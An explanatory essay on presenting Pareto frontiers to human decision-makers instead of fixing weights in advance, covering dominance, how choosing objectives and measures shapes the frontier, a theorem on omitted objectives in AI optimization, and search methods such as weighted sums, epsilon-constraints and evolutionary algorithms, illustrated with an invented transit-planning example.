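# Presenting Pareto frontiers to people instead of resolving tradeoffs inside an AI system

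## What a Pareto frontier is and why one would leave the weighing to people

Multi-objective optimization is the branch of applied mathematics that studies decisions with several conflicting goals. A city planning a transit network wants it to be both cheap and fast. A reservoir operator wants to generate power, store water for farmers and avoid floods. Usually no option is best for every goal, so someone has to decide how much of one goal to give up for another.

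A computer can help with this in two ways. It can apply a formula, fixed in advance, that combines all the goals into one score, and return the option with the best score. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the common approach among people who build systems that plan or learn from rewards. Or the computer can find every option for which no alternative does better on one goal without doing worse on another, and let people choose among them. This set of options is called the Pareto frontier, after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, although Francis Edgeworth had the idea earlier (Emmerich and Deutz, 2018, *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization*). *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization* (2025) describes computing the frontier and then presenting it to the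 person in charge as a canonical approach, but warns that the frontier is often too large for anyone to take in.

### Dominance and the frontier

Suppose a city has six plans for a transit network and compares them on two objectives, cost and mean journey time. An objective is a quantity that the computation has to make as large or as small as possible. Here, lower is better for both.

| Plan (invented) | Cost (£ billion) | Mean journey time (minutes) | On the frontier? |
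| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2.0 | 48 | yes |
| B | 2.6 | 41 | yes |
| C | 3.1 | 40 | yes |
| D | 3.4 | 33 | yes |
| E | 4.5 | 31 | yes |
| F | 3.6 | 37 | no, D dominates it |

Plan D costs £200 million less than plan F and gets people to their destinations four minutes sooner. Whatever the city thinks a minute is worth, it has no reason to build F. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one, so D dominates F. The Pareto frontier is the set of options that no feasible option dominates. From A to E, each plan costs more than the one before and has a shorter journey time, so none of these five plans dominates another, and together they form the frontier.

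Whether an option is dominated depends on what else is available. Only D dominates F, because A, B and C are slower than F and E is more expensive. If the engineers had never thought of D, F would have been on the frontier too.

In symbols, let $X$ be the set of feasible options and let $f_1, \dots, f_m$ be the objectives, each of which assigns a number to every option, with lower numbers better. (To maximize a quantity, minimize its negative.) Option $x$ dominates option $y$ if

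$$f_i(x) \le f_i(y) \text{ for every } i, \quad \text{and} \quad f_j(x) < f_j(y) \text{ for at least one } j.$$

The Pareto frontier is then

$$P = \{x \in X : \text{no } y \in X \text{ dominates } x\}.$$

Discarding the dominated options is safe as long as the decision-maker always prefers a better value on any objective when the other values stay the same. Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues (2023) explain in *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* that the decision-maker, whoever picks one of the options, may be a single official, a committee of stakeholders or a city council. A council that meets the assumption may want A, E or anything in between, but it cannot want F, which is dominated.

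Özer and Wolfert (2026), in *Ordering Is Not Deciding*, dispute the assumption because people often want a target level, such as a certain urban density, number of staff or temperature, and not an extreme. They constructed six small problems, each with two measured quantities and at most two people, and checked whether the option with the highest combined preference remained after filtering. Even when they computed a separate frontier for each of the four combinations of "more is better" and "less is better" and pooled all four, the best option was missing in some of the problems. If every value of one quantity can go with every value of the other, the feasible options fill a rectangle and each frontier is a single corner. The pooled list then contains only the four corners, so a person whose ideal lies in the middle will not find it there.

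Özer and Wolfert do not estimate how often this happens. An analyst can fix the problem fairly simply by replacing the raw quantity with its distance from the target or, where two people want different levels of the same thing, by counting each person's satisfaction as a separate objective. Dominance then works as it should. But the analyst has to learn the targets before the computation starts, so some human judgment is needed well before any final choice.

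### From five plans to one

Even a sound frontier leaves the city with five plans to choose from. *Preference-Based Optimisation for Integrated Design and Group Decision-Making* (2026) argues that Pareto optimality can filter options but can't decide among those that remain, because its definition doesn't rank them. Choosing one requires further information about what people want.

A scalarization supplies that information as a formula. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, define it as a function that projects the values on all the objectives to a single number, with a list of weights as its parameters. The most familiar kind is the weighted sum,

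$$s(x) = w_1 f_1(x) + \dots + w_m f_m(x),$$

where each weight $w_i$ fixes how much one unit of objective $i$ counts. For the invented transit plans, the city could put a price on each minute of mean journey time and add the result to the cost. At £90 million a minute, plan B has the lowest total, 6.29 against 6.37 for D. At £110 million a minute, D has the lowest total, 7.03 against 7.11 for B. So a modest change in a figure that few councillors could defend to the nearest £20 million moves the city to a plan that costs £800 million more.

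### Before, after or during the search

People can state their preferences before the computer searches for options, during the search, or after it has finished. *An Overview of Techniques for Solving Multiobjective Mathematical Programs* compared the advantages and disadvantages of these three approaches as early as 1984.

When a person chooses before the search (called a priori in the literature), they supply the weights, or some other complete rule for ranking outcomes, and the computer returns one option. This leaves the person little to do afterward, but the choice is difficult because they have to decide how much of one objective to trade for another before seeing the options.

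Choosing after the search (a posteriori) reverses this. The computer needs only the objectives and which direction is better on each. The person then sees the finished options and the trade-offs among them, and picks one. They don't have to produce any weights, but they do have to read and compare the options, and there may be a great many.

With interactive methods, the person answers questions throughout the search, for instance by naming the levels they hope to reach and revising them after seeing the results. This takes sustained attention. Miettinen, Hakanen and Podkopaev (2016) note in *Interactive Nonlinear Multiobjective Optimization Methods* that a session can end because the decision-maker gets tired. They also count a fourth class of methods, which ask nobody for preferences.

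Even when the choice comes after the search, a person doesn't always make it. Roijers and colleagues describe a public transport system that has to keep down both commuting time and pollution. Suppose that economists can put a cost on lost working time, and that the operator has to buy pollution credits at a price that changes daily. Planning afresh every morning may take too much computation. The operator can instead compute, once, a set of plans that includes the best one for any price, then select a plan each day from the price alone, without human judgment.

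Roijers and colleagues contrast this with decision support, in which people select a plan directly and nobody writes the formula down. It applies when the economists cannot put a reliable figure on the lost time, when a new train line would spoil a beautiful view, or when the decision belongs to a committee whose members have different agendas. These are the cases in which leaving the weighing to people is a serious proposal.

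### The case for choosing afterwards

The main argument is that people may struggle to tell an engineer their preferences in advance. Setting weights means judging hypothetical trade-offs, which Roijers and colleagues say can be much harder than choosing among actual alternatives. They point out that decision analysts normally present the alternatives before asking for preferences. Osika and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people often work out their preferences as they choose. If so, people may not yet have the preferences that a questionnaire about weights is meant to measure.

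Experiments on stated weights give the argument a fair amount of support. Many methods rescale each objective so that the worst available value scores 0 and the best scores 10. The right weight then depends on how far apart those two values are. If the transit plans' journey times differ by two minutes instead of 17, the weight on journey time should be 2/17 as large, before the weights are brought back to a common total. People adjust much less than that. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found too small an adjustment with two methods of asking for weights. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, reviewed this and similar work using an index on which 1 is a full adjustment and 0 is none. The mean for von Nitzsch and Weber's experiments was 0.34.

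Monat constructs an example of the damage this can do. A buyer compares three cars priced at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100, and gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. Rescaling turns the $200 spread into the full range from 0 to 10. The cheapest car wins with a score of 7.0, against 4.1 for the runner-up, even though it is worst or joint worst on everything except price. The buyer does care most about price, but set that weight without considering how little the prices differ.

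The way an analyst asks people for their weights makes a large difference, though. In a 1995 study by Fischer, which Monat reviews, asking people directly how important each attribute was gave an index of 0.12, while methods built on explicit trade-offs gave between 0.63 and 0.78. Trade-off methods can be biased, however. In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) had 336 participants weigh three attributes of an apartment. The procedure builds its questions around one reference attribute, and the resulting weights depended on whether that was the most or least important one. Using both as references reduced the bias.

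The weights people state are therefore unreliable, but better questions improve them, and Monat's remedy is to change the scale rather than have people choose later. The argument for choosing afterwards also depends on people being more consistent when they pick from a finished list. These experiments didn't test that, because they measured only the weights.

A single score also hides the tradeoff behind a decision. Hayes and colleagues imagine asking a robot why it smashed a vase. If the robot has one combined objective, it can report only that swerving would have lowered its expected score by 3.451. With separate objectives, it could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by 0.5 percent. The owner might then decide that the robot overestimates the risk to the dog, or that the risk is real but worth accepting. Likewise, a council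 choosing between the invented transit plans can debate whether eight minutes is worth £800 million, which it couldn't do with only the total scores of 7.03 and 7.11.

Hayes and colleagues also object to how engineers arrive at the formula. Engineers choose some weights, look at how the system behaves, adjust the weights, and stop when the behavior seems acceptable. They never see most of the alternatives, so the result may be far from the best available. They are also guessing at the preferences of whoever ought to be deciding, perhaps a government in the case of a reservoir. As an example, Hayes and colleagues cite two studies of a controller for a wet clutch, which has to engage quickly and smoothly. The earlier study used a single score and got acceptable results, but the later one tried several scoring formulas and found better controllers.

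*ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) describes the same problem in industry. At the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, managers have to balance cost against service quality when assigning orders to couriers. They can supply weights if pressed, but differences in scale and units make it hard to predict what a given weight will do, and tuning can take many resource-intensive runs without producing what the managers wanted.

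Some researchers doubt that any of this requires special treatment. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that everything we mean by goals can be understood as maximizing one cumulative reward. Roijers and colleagues partly agree, saying that whoever picks an option from the frontier is applying a scalarization, even if only in their head. In the invented example, a council that picks D over B pays £100 million for each minute saved, and by passing over E it declines to pay £550 million for each further minute. Presenting the frontier therefore doesn't remove the weighing, but it changes who does it and what they see when they do.

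AI safety researchers have another reason to be interested in this approach. *Thoughts on Human Models*, a 2019 essay that also uses the design of a city's transit system as its example, argues that when a design looks good to people, this is stronger evidence that it is good if the AI system that produced it had no model of what people approve of. A system that only computes options may not need such a model, because it does not have to predict which option people will prefer.

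That hope depends on confining human judgment to the final choice. But somebody has already picked the objectives and said which direction is better on each, so judgment may not be confined to that step. The arrangement also may not work when there are ten objectives instead of two, or when people cannot say clearly what their objectives are.

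## Choosing the objectives, and what a missing one costs

Each of the invented transit plans came with two numbers, its cost and its mean journey time. Whoever chose those two could also have counted carbon emissions, noise, or the number of homes to be demolished, and the city might then have seen a different list of plans. People choose the objectives, measures, constraints and model before any optimization begins, in a stage called problem formulation.

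### What people settle before the search

Somebody has to decide which concerns become objectives. *Participatory Framework for Assessment and Improvement of Tools (ParFAIT)* (Smith, Kasprzyk and Dilling, 2017) describes how seven researchers and 12 water managers from six utilities on Colorado's Front Range spent six hours in 2015 designing a realistic test problem for planning software. The researchers arrived with four objectives: less time under water restrictions, lower costs, more water in storage at the end of the year, and more time with reservoirs above a given level. The managers accepted all four and added seven more, including greenhouse gas emissions, hydropower and how quickly the system recovers from a failure. But they worried that long-term costs were so uncertain that including them might distort the results. The test problem the researchers eventually built minimizes the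 volume of new storage instead of cost, partly because storage is expensive.

A concern can also become a constraint, a limit that every option has to meet. People then can't trade it against the objectives, because the computer discards every option that breaks the limit. If the city in the invented example had capped spending at £3 billion, only plans A and B would have remained, and the council would never have learned that D, at £400 million over the cap, is eight minutes faster than B.

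The Colorado managers wanted to treat reliability, meaning their ability to satisfy customers' demand, as a requirement they must meet in full. Researchers had usually treated it as one more objective, on which a utility might accept 98 percent instead of 99 if the savings were large enough. A second workshop, in 2016, suggests that the managers were more flexible than they sounded. Smith, Kasprzyk and Dilling (2019), in *Testing the potential of Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms (MOEAs) with Colorado water managers*, asked nine managers to pick plans for an imaginary utility whose policy allowed water restrictions in at most five years out of 25. In a scenario with 4°C of warming, every plan had at least five such years, and plans with exactly five required great sacrifices on at least two other objectives. Three managers kept to the policy. Four accepted one or two extra years of restrictions,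 and two picked plans with nine years of restrictions, reasoning that in such a climate lawns would have disappeared and customers would expect less.

So six of the nine chose plans that a strict constraint would have removed. Having no real customers to answer to probably made this easier. They could not relax the most basic requirement, that the utility always meet all indoor demand, because the researchers had kept it as a constraint.

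Each objective then needs a measure. Osika and colleagues give the example of reducing pollution, which an analyst might measure by the density of fine particles in the air or by an air quality index. Sometimes the choice of measure makes no difference. In Vietnam the government fixes the price of electricity, so a planner will rank every option the same way whether maximizing hydropower production or the revenue from it. But the choice often matters a good deal, especially when the measure adds up effects on different people or at different times.

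Suppose a city judges a new line by mean journey time. The line saves 100,000 passengers ten minutes each but adds twenty minutes to the journeys of another 10,000, because their bus no longer runs. The mean falls by about seven minutes, so the plan looks like an improvement. If the city had measured the longest journeys instead, the same plan might look like a failure. Using the mean assumes that a minute is worth the same to everyone, and people have long disagreed about which measure of fairness should replace it.

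Adding up over time raises the same problem. A planner sharing out irrigation water can add up the daily shortages, or square each one first. With squaring, ten days that are each short by one unit score 10, while a single day short by ten units scores 100, so the computer will favor many small shortages over a few large ones. That may well be what farmers want, but squaring the shortages assumes it.

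When the outcomes of each option are uncertain, analysts often compare the averages. Osika and colleagues point out that the resulting frontier can be incomplete for a decision-maker who cares about individual outcomes. For example, a cautious council might prefer a plan with a slightly worse average and no risk of disaster, but a frontier of averages may not contain it.

Finally, somebody decides which options the computer may consider. The researchers in Colorado suggested that a utility could raise prices to reduce demand. The managers rejected this, even as a temporary measure, because they thought a possible shortage was not a socially or politically acceptable reason to charge people more. They use surcharges only to recover lost revenue after a period of restrictions. This is a political judgment, and it means that no plan that relies on higher prices to reduce demand will appear on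 the frontier.

### A third objective for the transit plans

Suppose that the city now counts the homes that each plan would demolish. The costs and times are the same as before.

| Plan (invented) | Cost (£ billion) | Mean journey time (minutes) | Homes demolished | On the frontier with two objectives? | With three? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2.0 | 48 | 120 | yes | yes |
| B | 2.6 | 41 | 300 | yes | yes |
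| C | 3.1 | 40 | 40 | yes | yes |
| D | 3.4 | 33 | 350 | yes | yes |
| E | 4.5 | 31 | 500 | yes | yes |
| F | 3.6 | 37 | 20 | no | yes |

Plan F had dropped out because D is cheaper and faster. But F demolishes only 20 homes, fewer than any other plan, so once demolitions count as an objective, no plan dominates it and all six are on the frontier. A council that chose D from the earlier list would have demolished 330 more homes than under F to save £200 million and four minutes. It might have wanted that tradeoff, but it had no chance to consider it, because F was removed before the council saw the list.

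Apart from ties, adding an objective never removes an option from the Pareto frontier, and it can bring some back. Suppose option $y$ dominates option $x$ on three objectives. Then $y$ is at least as good as $x$ on the first two. If $y$ is better on either of them, it already dominated $x$ before the third was added. Otherwise, the options are tied on both. Leaving out an objective can therefore shorten the list, and the options it removes may be exactly those that do well on the missing objective.

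Including an unnecessary objective does less damage than leaving out a necessary one. Adding a measure that always ranks the options the same way as an existing one changes nothing, and adding one that ranks them slightly differently puts a few more options on the frontier for people to read. This favors including an objective when in doubt, although a frontier with many objectives can become too long to use.

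### How many of their own objectives people forget

The homes in the invented example are easy to think of, and residents would soon remind the council if it forgot them. But people can overlook objectives that matter to them, and *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) tested how often business students do this. In each of three studies, participants wrote down every objective relevant to an important decision. They then read a list of about 30 objectives, ticked those that mattered to them, and marked which of the ticked items matched something they had already written.

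| Study | Decision | Usable participants | Objectives ticked (mean) | Already listed | Recognized only on the printed list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Choosing a business school | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| 2 | Choosing a business school | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| 3 | Choosing a summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

People had left out slightly more than half of the objectives they later said were relevant. The students in the first two studies had already made the decision, so they had good reason to have thought about it. Those in the third were still making it, and had a week to think, with a reminder halfway through.

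The forgotten objectives were often important. In the first study, 71 percent of participants left out at least one of the five objectives they ranked highest, and 10 percent left out the most important one. Bond and colleagues worried that people might give a higher rank to objectives they had thought of themselves, so in the second study they waited a week before asking for the ranking. The figures rose to 79 and 35 percent. In the third study, participants rated importance from 1 to 9, giving the objectives they had listed an average of 7.4 and the ones they had forgotten an average of 6.8.

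The ratings are some evidence that people don't just tick whatever a researcher puts in front of them. When the researchers added an objective that nobody had mentioned, being able to mentor other employees, its average rating was only 2.9. A printed list can also inflate the count by splitting one concern into several. For example, the internship list has separate entries for enhancing one's resume and for becoming more attractive to employers. On the other hand, participants could match one of their own items to several entries, and they did so generously. One matched "provides an enjoyable environment" to making good networking contacts. Bond and colleagues think their method overstates how complete people's lists were. On balance this seems right, though I would not put much weight on the exact fraction.

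The same thing happened at Seagate, the disk-drive maker. In 1995 Keeney began interviewing 12 of its executives about the goals of a software business the company was assembling from firms it had bought. Each discussion lasted about an hour, and the executives could revise their lists afterwards. Their combined list had 39 specific objectives, and they agreed that it described what the company wanted. On average each executive had named 14 of the 39, and only one had named more than half.

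That result also suggests asking many people separately and merging their answers. In a follow-up paper, *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) tested several ways of helping one person do better. Giving people the names of categories to think about led them to list more objectives, with no loss of quality. So did challenging them to try again and warning them that important objectives were missing. Sample objectives helped less, as did a challenge without the warning.

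None of these studies tested whether people with longer lists make better decisions, and Bond and colleagues say so. The Colorado workshop offers some evidence that the list affects the decision. The nine managers each picked two of 20 plans while seeing how the plans scored on two objectives, the volume of new storage and the amount of available water that the utility would fail to use. They then picked again from the same plans with four objectives on the screen. Two managers kept both picks, three replaced one, and four replaced both.

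Smith and colleagues had no comparison group that simply chose twice, so some of the managers might have changed their minds anyway. But the exercise was milder than leaving objectives out of the search itself. The researchers had selected the 20 plans from about 1,000 that the computer found using the full set of objectives. A search with only two objectives would probably have discarded some of the 20 before any manager saw them.

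### Four versions of one reservoir problem

People can also name the right objective and measure it badly. In *Rival framings*, Quinn, Reed and colleagues (2017) studied the four largest reservoirs in Vietnam's Red River basin, which have to generate hydropower, supply farms with water and protect Hanoi from floods. Full reservoirs generate more power but leave less room to catch a flood. The researchers measured the same three goals in four different ways and computed a frontier of operating policies for each.

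The Worst Case version was meant to be very cautious about floods. It gave each day a damage score based on the water level in Hanoi. The score started at 6 meters, rose slowly up to 11.25 meters and then rose very steeply, to keep the river below the top of the dikes at 13.4 meters. The computer ran every policy through 50 artificial river records, each 20 years long, averaged the damage score over each record, and took the worst of the 50 averages as the policy's result. Vietnam's flood-control committee suggested the damage function, stakeholders supplied the alarm levels, and the agriculture ministry had asked for conservative policies.

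A second version used 1,000 one-year records. It measured how far each year's peak water level rose above 11.25 meters, and it minimized the level that the river exceeds in only one year out of 100. This level also had to stay below the top of the dikes, and a separate objective covered how long the water stays above 6 meters. The other two versions kept the same measure of peak floods but used averages for power, water supply and the duration of high water. One of them was also designed to reduce year-to-year variation in power production.

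The researchers then scored every policy on the measures from all four versions, using both the original records and a set 100 times as large. As a group, the Worst Case policies did well on hydropower by every measure, but several failed to protect Hanoi against a once-in-100-years flood, even though they were meant to be cautious. They failed because of the 20-year average, which could hide a severe flood among dry years and give a policy that allowed frequent small floods the same score as one that allowed a rare catastrophe. The scores were also unstable. On the larger set of records they became much worse, and some policies that had looked poor now looked better than their rivals.

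Choosing carefully from the finished frontier would not have solved this. Quinn and colleagues took three policies from the Worst Case frontier: the best for power, the best for floods and a compromise. The frontier appeared to offer a choice between power and safety, but all three policies led to nearly the same water levels in Hanoi, and all resembled the policy that was best for power on the second frontier. An official who cared only about floods would have picked a policy that lets the river over the dikes more often than the best flood policy on the second frontier does, though this is rare under both.

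Rewarding steady power production, another reasonable-sounding objective, led to low output because reducing variation penalizes unusually good years as well as bad ones. In an average year, the steadiest policies produced about as much power as the second version's policies did in their worst one percent of years.

Quinn and colleagues recommend computing several frontiers and testing each one on the measures used for the others. This takes a lot of computing time, 1.7 million hours for the three additional versions. Their evidence comes from one river basin, so we can't tell from it how often a measure goes wrong like this. No version was best at everything, because the policies that protected Hanoi better produced less power on average. The method can also only catch a mistake that at least one version avoids, so if nobody thinks to include the homes, it won't reveal that they are missing.

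### When the best plan is a dominated one

In *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning* (1979), Brill argued that models of public decisions leave out important elements, so the best plan may lie in the "inferior region", among the dominated options. In the invented example, Plan F is dominated in the model but best for any council that cares enough about homes. Brill's argument covers multi-objective models as well as those that only minimize cost. Using several objectives makes an omission less likely, but any objective left out can still make the best plan appear dominated.

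A theorem from AI research shows how bad the harm can be. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved it in 2020, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the world by $L$ attributes, $s_1, \dots, s_L$, and assume that people always want more of each. Resources are limited, so a state of the world is feasible only if

$$C(s_1, \dots, s_L) \le 0,$$

where $C$ is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises. In other words, more of anything uses up resources. Each attribute also has a floor, $b_i$, below which it cannot fall. An AI system then optimizes a score that depends on only some of the attributes. The theorem says that if the process settles down, every attribute missing from the score ends up at its floor.

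If a missing attribute is still above its floor, the system can raise its score by lowering that attribute a little and spending the freed resources on one that does count. It therefore hasn't finished optimizing until the missing attribute reaches its floor. Whether this is a disaster depends on what life is like at the floor. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also work out the conditions under which people can end up arbitrarily badly off.

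Their theorem concerns a system that maximizes a single score, but under the same assumptions, letting people choose from a frontier is no safer. Suppose the computer calculates a frontier from the listed attributes alone, and some missing attribute is above its floor at a point on it. The same exchange would raise one listed attribute and leave the other listed ones unchanged. The new point would dominate the old one, so the old one could not have been on the frontier. The missing attributes are therefore at their floors whichever point on the frontier people choose.

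The theorem's result doesn't hold for the invented transit plans. On the frontier for cost and time, the number of demolished homes ranges from 40 under C to 500 under E. The theorem requires a smooth exchange between the attributes, and the city has only six separate plans. But suppose the engineers let a computer adjust the route street by street. For every plan on the frontier, it would straighten the line wherever a detour around houses adds a few seconds. A finer and more powerful search therefore brings the city closer to the theorem's conclusion.

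The assumption about resources can also fail, which helps the city. If the city has to compensate the owners of demolished homes, sparing a home may save money. The cost objective then protects homes to some extent, even though nobody listed homes as an objective. The harm from leaving out an objective depends largely on whether the listed ones happen to favor the same choices.

### Keeping the near misses

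Brill's answer was for planners to use models to generate alternatives and stimulate their own ideas, instead of treating a model's output as the solution. *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, published in 1982, develops this into a method and applies it to land use planning. It starts from the observation that a problem often has many solutions that score nearly the same on everything in the model but are drastically different plans. Some of them may be much better on issues the model leaves out.

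One can write the idea as a second optimization. Start with a good plan $x^*$ and choose a tolerance $\tau$, such as 15 percent. Then look for a plan $x$ that is as different from $x^*$ as possible, subject to

$$f_i(x) \le (1 + \tau)\, f_i(x^*) \quad \text{for every objective } i.$$

The difference here lies in what the city would build, such as the streets and stations on the route, and not in the scores.

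Suppose the council in the invented example, still looking only at cost and time, leans towards D. With a tolerance of 15 percent, a plan may cost up to £3.91 billion and take up to 37.95 minutes. Plan F qualifies, at £3.6 billion and 37 minutes. Plan C takes too long, at 40 minutes, and the other three also fall outside the limits. So the council would see D and F side by side. If F follows a different route, somebody is likely to ask why, and the homes may come up in the answer.

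In terms of the theorem, the tolerance leaves some resources unspent on the listed objectives, and these can go to things that nobody listed, though the method doesn't guarantee that they will. Two plans can differ in many ways that don't matter, and the computer can't identify the differences that do. Choosing the tolerance also requires another judgment. At 10 percent, the limit on journey time would have been 36.3 minutes, and the council would have lost F again. C, which demolishes only 40 homes and costs £300 million less than D, appears on the ordinary frontier but not within the tolerance. A city that is worried about missing objectives would do well to look at both lists.

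Finding a missing objective also requires looking at more than the scores. In the second Colorado workshop, managers could see what each plan would build as well as how it performed. One manager noticed that some plans split a small amount of new storage among several small projects, which could make the plans hard to carry out. The storage objective counted only total volume, so a table of objective values would not have shown this problem.

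### When more is not better

A more radical objection is that people's preferred plan may be off the frontier even when no concern is missing. The opening section described small examples of this from Özer and Wolfert. *Preference-Based Optimisation for Integrated Design and Group Decision-Making* makes it a general argument against the method. Greater urban density, for instance, improves efficiency only until congestion sets in, and hurrying a project reduces delays but adds risks. People can also disagree about whether an effect is a benefit or a drawback. The paper concludes that optimization should work directly on preferences people supply in advance and return one plan.

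Counting each person's satisfaction as an objective, the remedy from the opening section, answers these examples in general. Let $v_p(x)$ be how satisfied person $p$ would be with plan $x$. Take any rule for combining these satisfactions that gives a higher total when one person is more satisfied and nobody is less so. No plan can dominate the one with the highest total on the satisfactions, because a plan that did would have a higher total. So the group's preferred plan always lies on the frontier if the objectives are the satisfactions $v_p$. It can lie off the frontier for density because the analyst stated the objective wrongly, as "more density" when people wanted something else.

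The objection still has some practical force, because the analyst has to ask everyone beforehand how they feel about each level of density. But a target is often enough, and people can name one much more easily than they can say how many millions of pounds a given change in density is worth.

If people can't name even a target density, the analyst can avoid treating either higher or lower density as better. The computer then lets one plan dominate another only if both have the same density. It could calculate separate frontiers of cost and time for 60, 80 and 100 homes per hectare. The council would have three lists to read instead of one, but nobody would have to choose a density before seeing the costs and times possible at each level.

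## How the system computes the non-dominated options

A computer can find the Pareto frontier of six transit plans by comparing every pair, but most real problems have far too many options for that. *Reducing adverse impacts of Amazon hydropower expansion* (Flecker, Shi et al., 2022) covers 509 existing and proposed dams in the Amazon basin. A portfolio can include or omit each dam, so there are $2^{509}$ portfolios, or about $10^{153}$. No computer could list them all, so the system has to search, and some search methods cannot reach every option on the frontier.

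### Weighted sums

The simplest method is to find the option with the lowest weighted sum, record it, change the weights and repeat. For the invented transit plans, the sum is journey time plus λ times cost, where λ is the number of extra minutes the city would accept to save £1 billion.

| Plan (invented) | λ = 1 | λ = 5 | λ = 11 | λ = 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50.0 | 58.0 | 70.0 | **78.0** |
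| B | 43.6 | 54.0 | **69.6** | 80.0 |
| C | 43.1 | 55.5 | 74.1 | 86.5 |
| D | 36.4 | **50.0** | 70.4 | 84.0 |
| E | **35.5** | 53.5 | 80.5 | 98.5 |
| F | 40.6 | 55.0 | 76.6 | 91.0 |

A ranks first when λ is above 11.7, B when it is between 10 and 11.7, D when it is between 1.8 and 10, and E when it is below 1.8. C never ranks first, although no plan dominates it, because no value of λ places it above both B and D. C costs £500 million more than B and saves one minute, so it ranks above B only if λ is below 2. It costs £300 million less than D but takes seven minutes longer, so it ranks above D only if λ is above 23.3.

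Trying more weights doesn't help. To search efficiently, the computer starts with the two extremes, A and E, and tries the λ at which they tie, 6.8. D beats both there, so the computer next tries the λ at which A and D tie, then the λ at which D and E tie, and so on. After seven runs it has found A, B, D and E and established that no other λ will produce a new plan.

On a graph with cost along the bottom and time up the side, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Minimizing the sum means sliding that line towards the lower left as far as possible while it still touches a plan. At C's cost of £3.1 billion, the line from B to D passes through 36 minutes. C is at 40 minutes, above that line, so the sliding line never ends at C. The general reason is that straight lines cannot be tangent to the non-convex parts of a frontier, as Chiu (2025) explains in *An Algorithm for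 Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects*.

The option with the best weighted sum is always non-dominated if every weight is positive, as the previous section showed for people's satisfactions. The reverse, that every non-dominated option wins for some set of weights, holds only when the achievable results form a convex set, and some of the weights may have to be zero. A set is convex if every point on the straight line between any two of its points is also in the set. When the achievable results aren't convex, Ceyhan notes, weighted sums generally find only the "supported" options, those that a sliding line can touch.

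Minimizing a weighted sum of the criteria can miss nearly all of a frontier. Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, tried 99 different weightings on a curve that bulges away from the ideal, with both criteria running from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). Every weighting selected one of the two ends of the curve. With equal weights, the balanced design scores 0.562 because it has 0.562 on both criteria. Each end has 0 on one criterion and 1 on the other, so it gets a better score of 0.5. People who saw only these results might conclude that no compromise was available.

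### Limits on the other objectives

The epsilon-constraint method minimizes one objective and puts a limit, which textbooks write as $\varepsilon_i$, on each of the others:

$$\text{minimize } f_j(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_i(x) \le \varepsilon_i \text{ for every } i \ne j.$$

If the city minimizes journey time with cost capped at £3.2 billion, only A, B and C qualify, and C is the fastest of them. The method can reach any non-dominated option $x^*$, whatever the shape of the frontier, if each limit is set to the value $x^*$ has on that objective. An option that met those limits and did better on the remaining objective would dominate $x^*$, so no such option exists.

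The computer can find the whole frontier by first running without a cap, which gives E, and then repeatedly setting the cap just below the cost of the last plan it found. Those runs give D, C, B and A, and a sixth run finds no plan. Varying the cap lets the council see every plan on the frontier, which a fixed spending limit would not.

The number of runs grows quickly with the number of objectives. Ten limits on one objective take ten runs, but ten on each of five objectives take 100,000, so analysts often do only a few. *Sustainable Hydropower Planning in Gabon* (2022) first maximized revenue with no limit on environmental damage. The best plan had 27 projects and cut the length of free-flowing river from 15,025 to 4,227 kilometers. With a lower assumed price for electricity, the best plan had ten projects and left 9,150 kilometers. A third run kept the lower price, required at least 12,000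 kilometers of free-flowing river, and left one whole sub-basin intact. The last two runs give two points on a frontier of revenue against free-flowing river, which show that there is a tradeoff but not where it becomes steep.

### Distance to a reference point

A third family of methods measures how far each option falls short of a reference point, such as the best available value on every objective. For the transit plans this is £2 billion and 31 minutes, a combination that no plan achieves. The computer first rescales each objective so that 0 is the best value on the frontier and 1 is the worst. It then takes the larger of each plan's two shortfalls and picks the plan for which this number is smallest. With equal weights, the larger shortfall is 1.00 for A and E, 0.64 for F, 0.59 for B, 0.56 for D and 0.53 for C, so the computer picks C.

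This is the Chebyshev method. Frommann uses a refinement called an achievement function,

$$\max_i \, w_i\,|c_i - z_i| \;+\; \rho \sum_i w_i\,|c_i - z_i|,$$

where $c_i$ is the rescaled value, $z_i$ the reference value and $\rho$ a small number such as 0.001. The second term mainly breaks ties between options with the same largest shortfall. On the curve where weighted sums found only the ends, this function also found points in between.

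Options with the same largest shortfall lie on a line with a right-angled corner, and the corner fits into dents in the frontier that a straight line can't reach. The drawback is that the computer has to minimize a maximum, which Chiu describes as a more difficult problem. Several interactive methods are based on letting people choose the reference point and move it as they learn.

### Evolutionary search

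Instead of finding one option per run, an evolutionary algorithm improves a whole population of options at once. The Colorado water plans in the previous section came from a search of this kind. A widely used version, NSGA-II, works as follows:

1. Generate a population of options, often at random, and compute every objective for each.
2. Put the options that no other member dominates in the first rank. Set them aside, put the non-dominated options among the rest in the second rank, and continue until every option has a rank.
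3. Keep the best ranks. If only part of a rank fits, prefer options whose neighbors on the frontier are far away.
4. Combine and randomly alter the survivors to make new options, then return to step 2.

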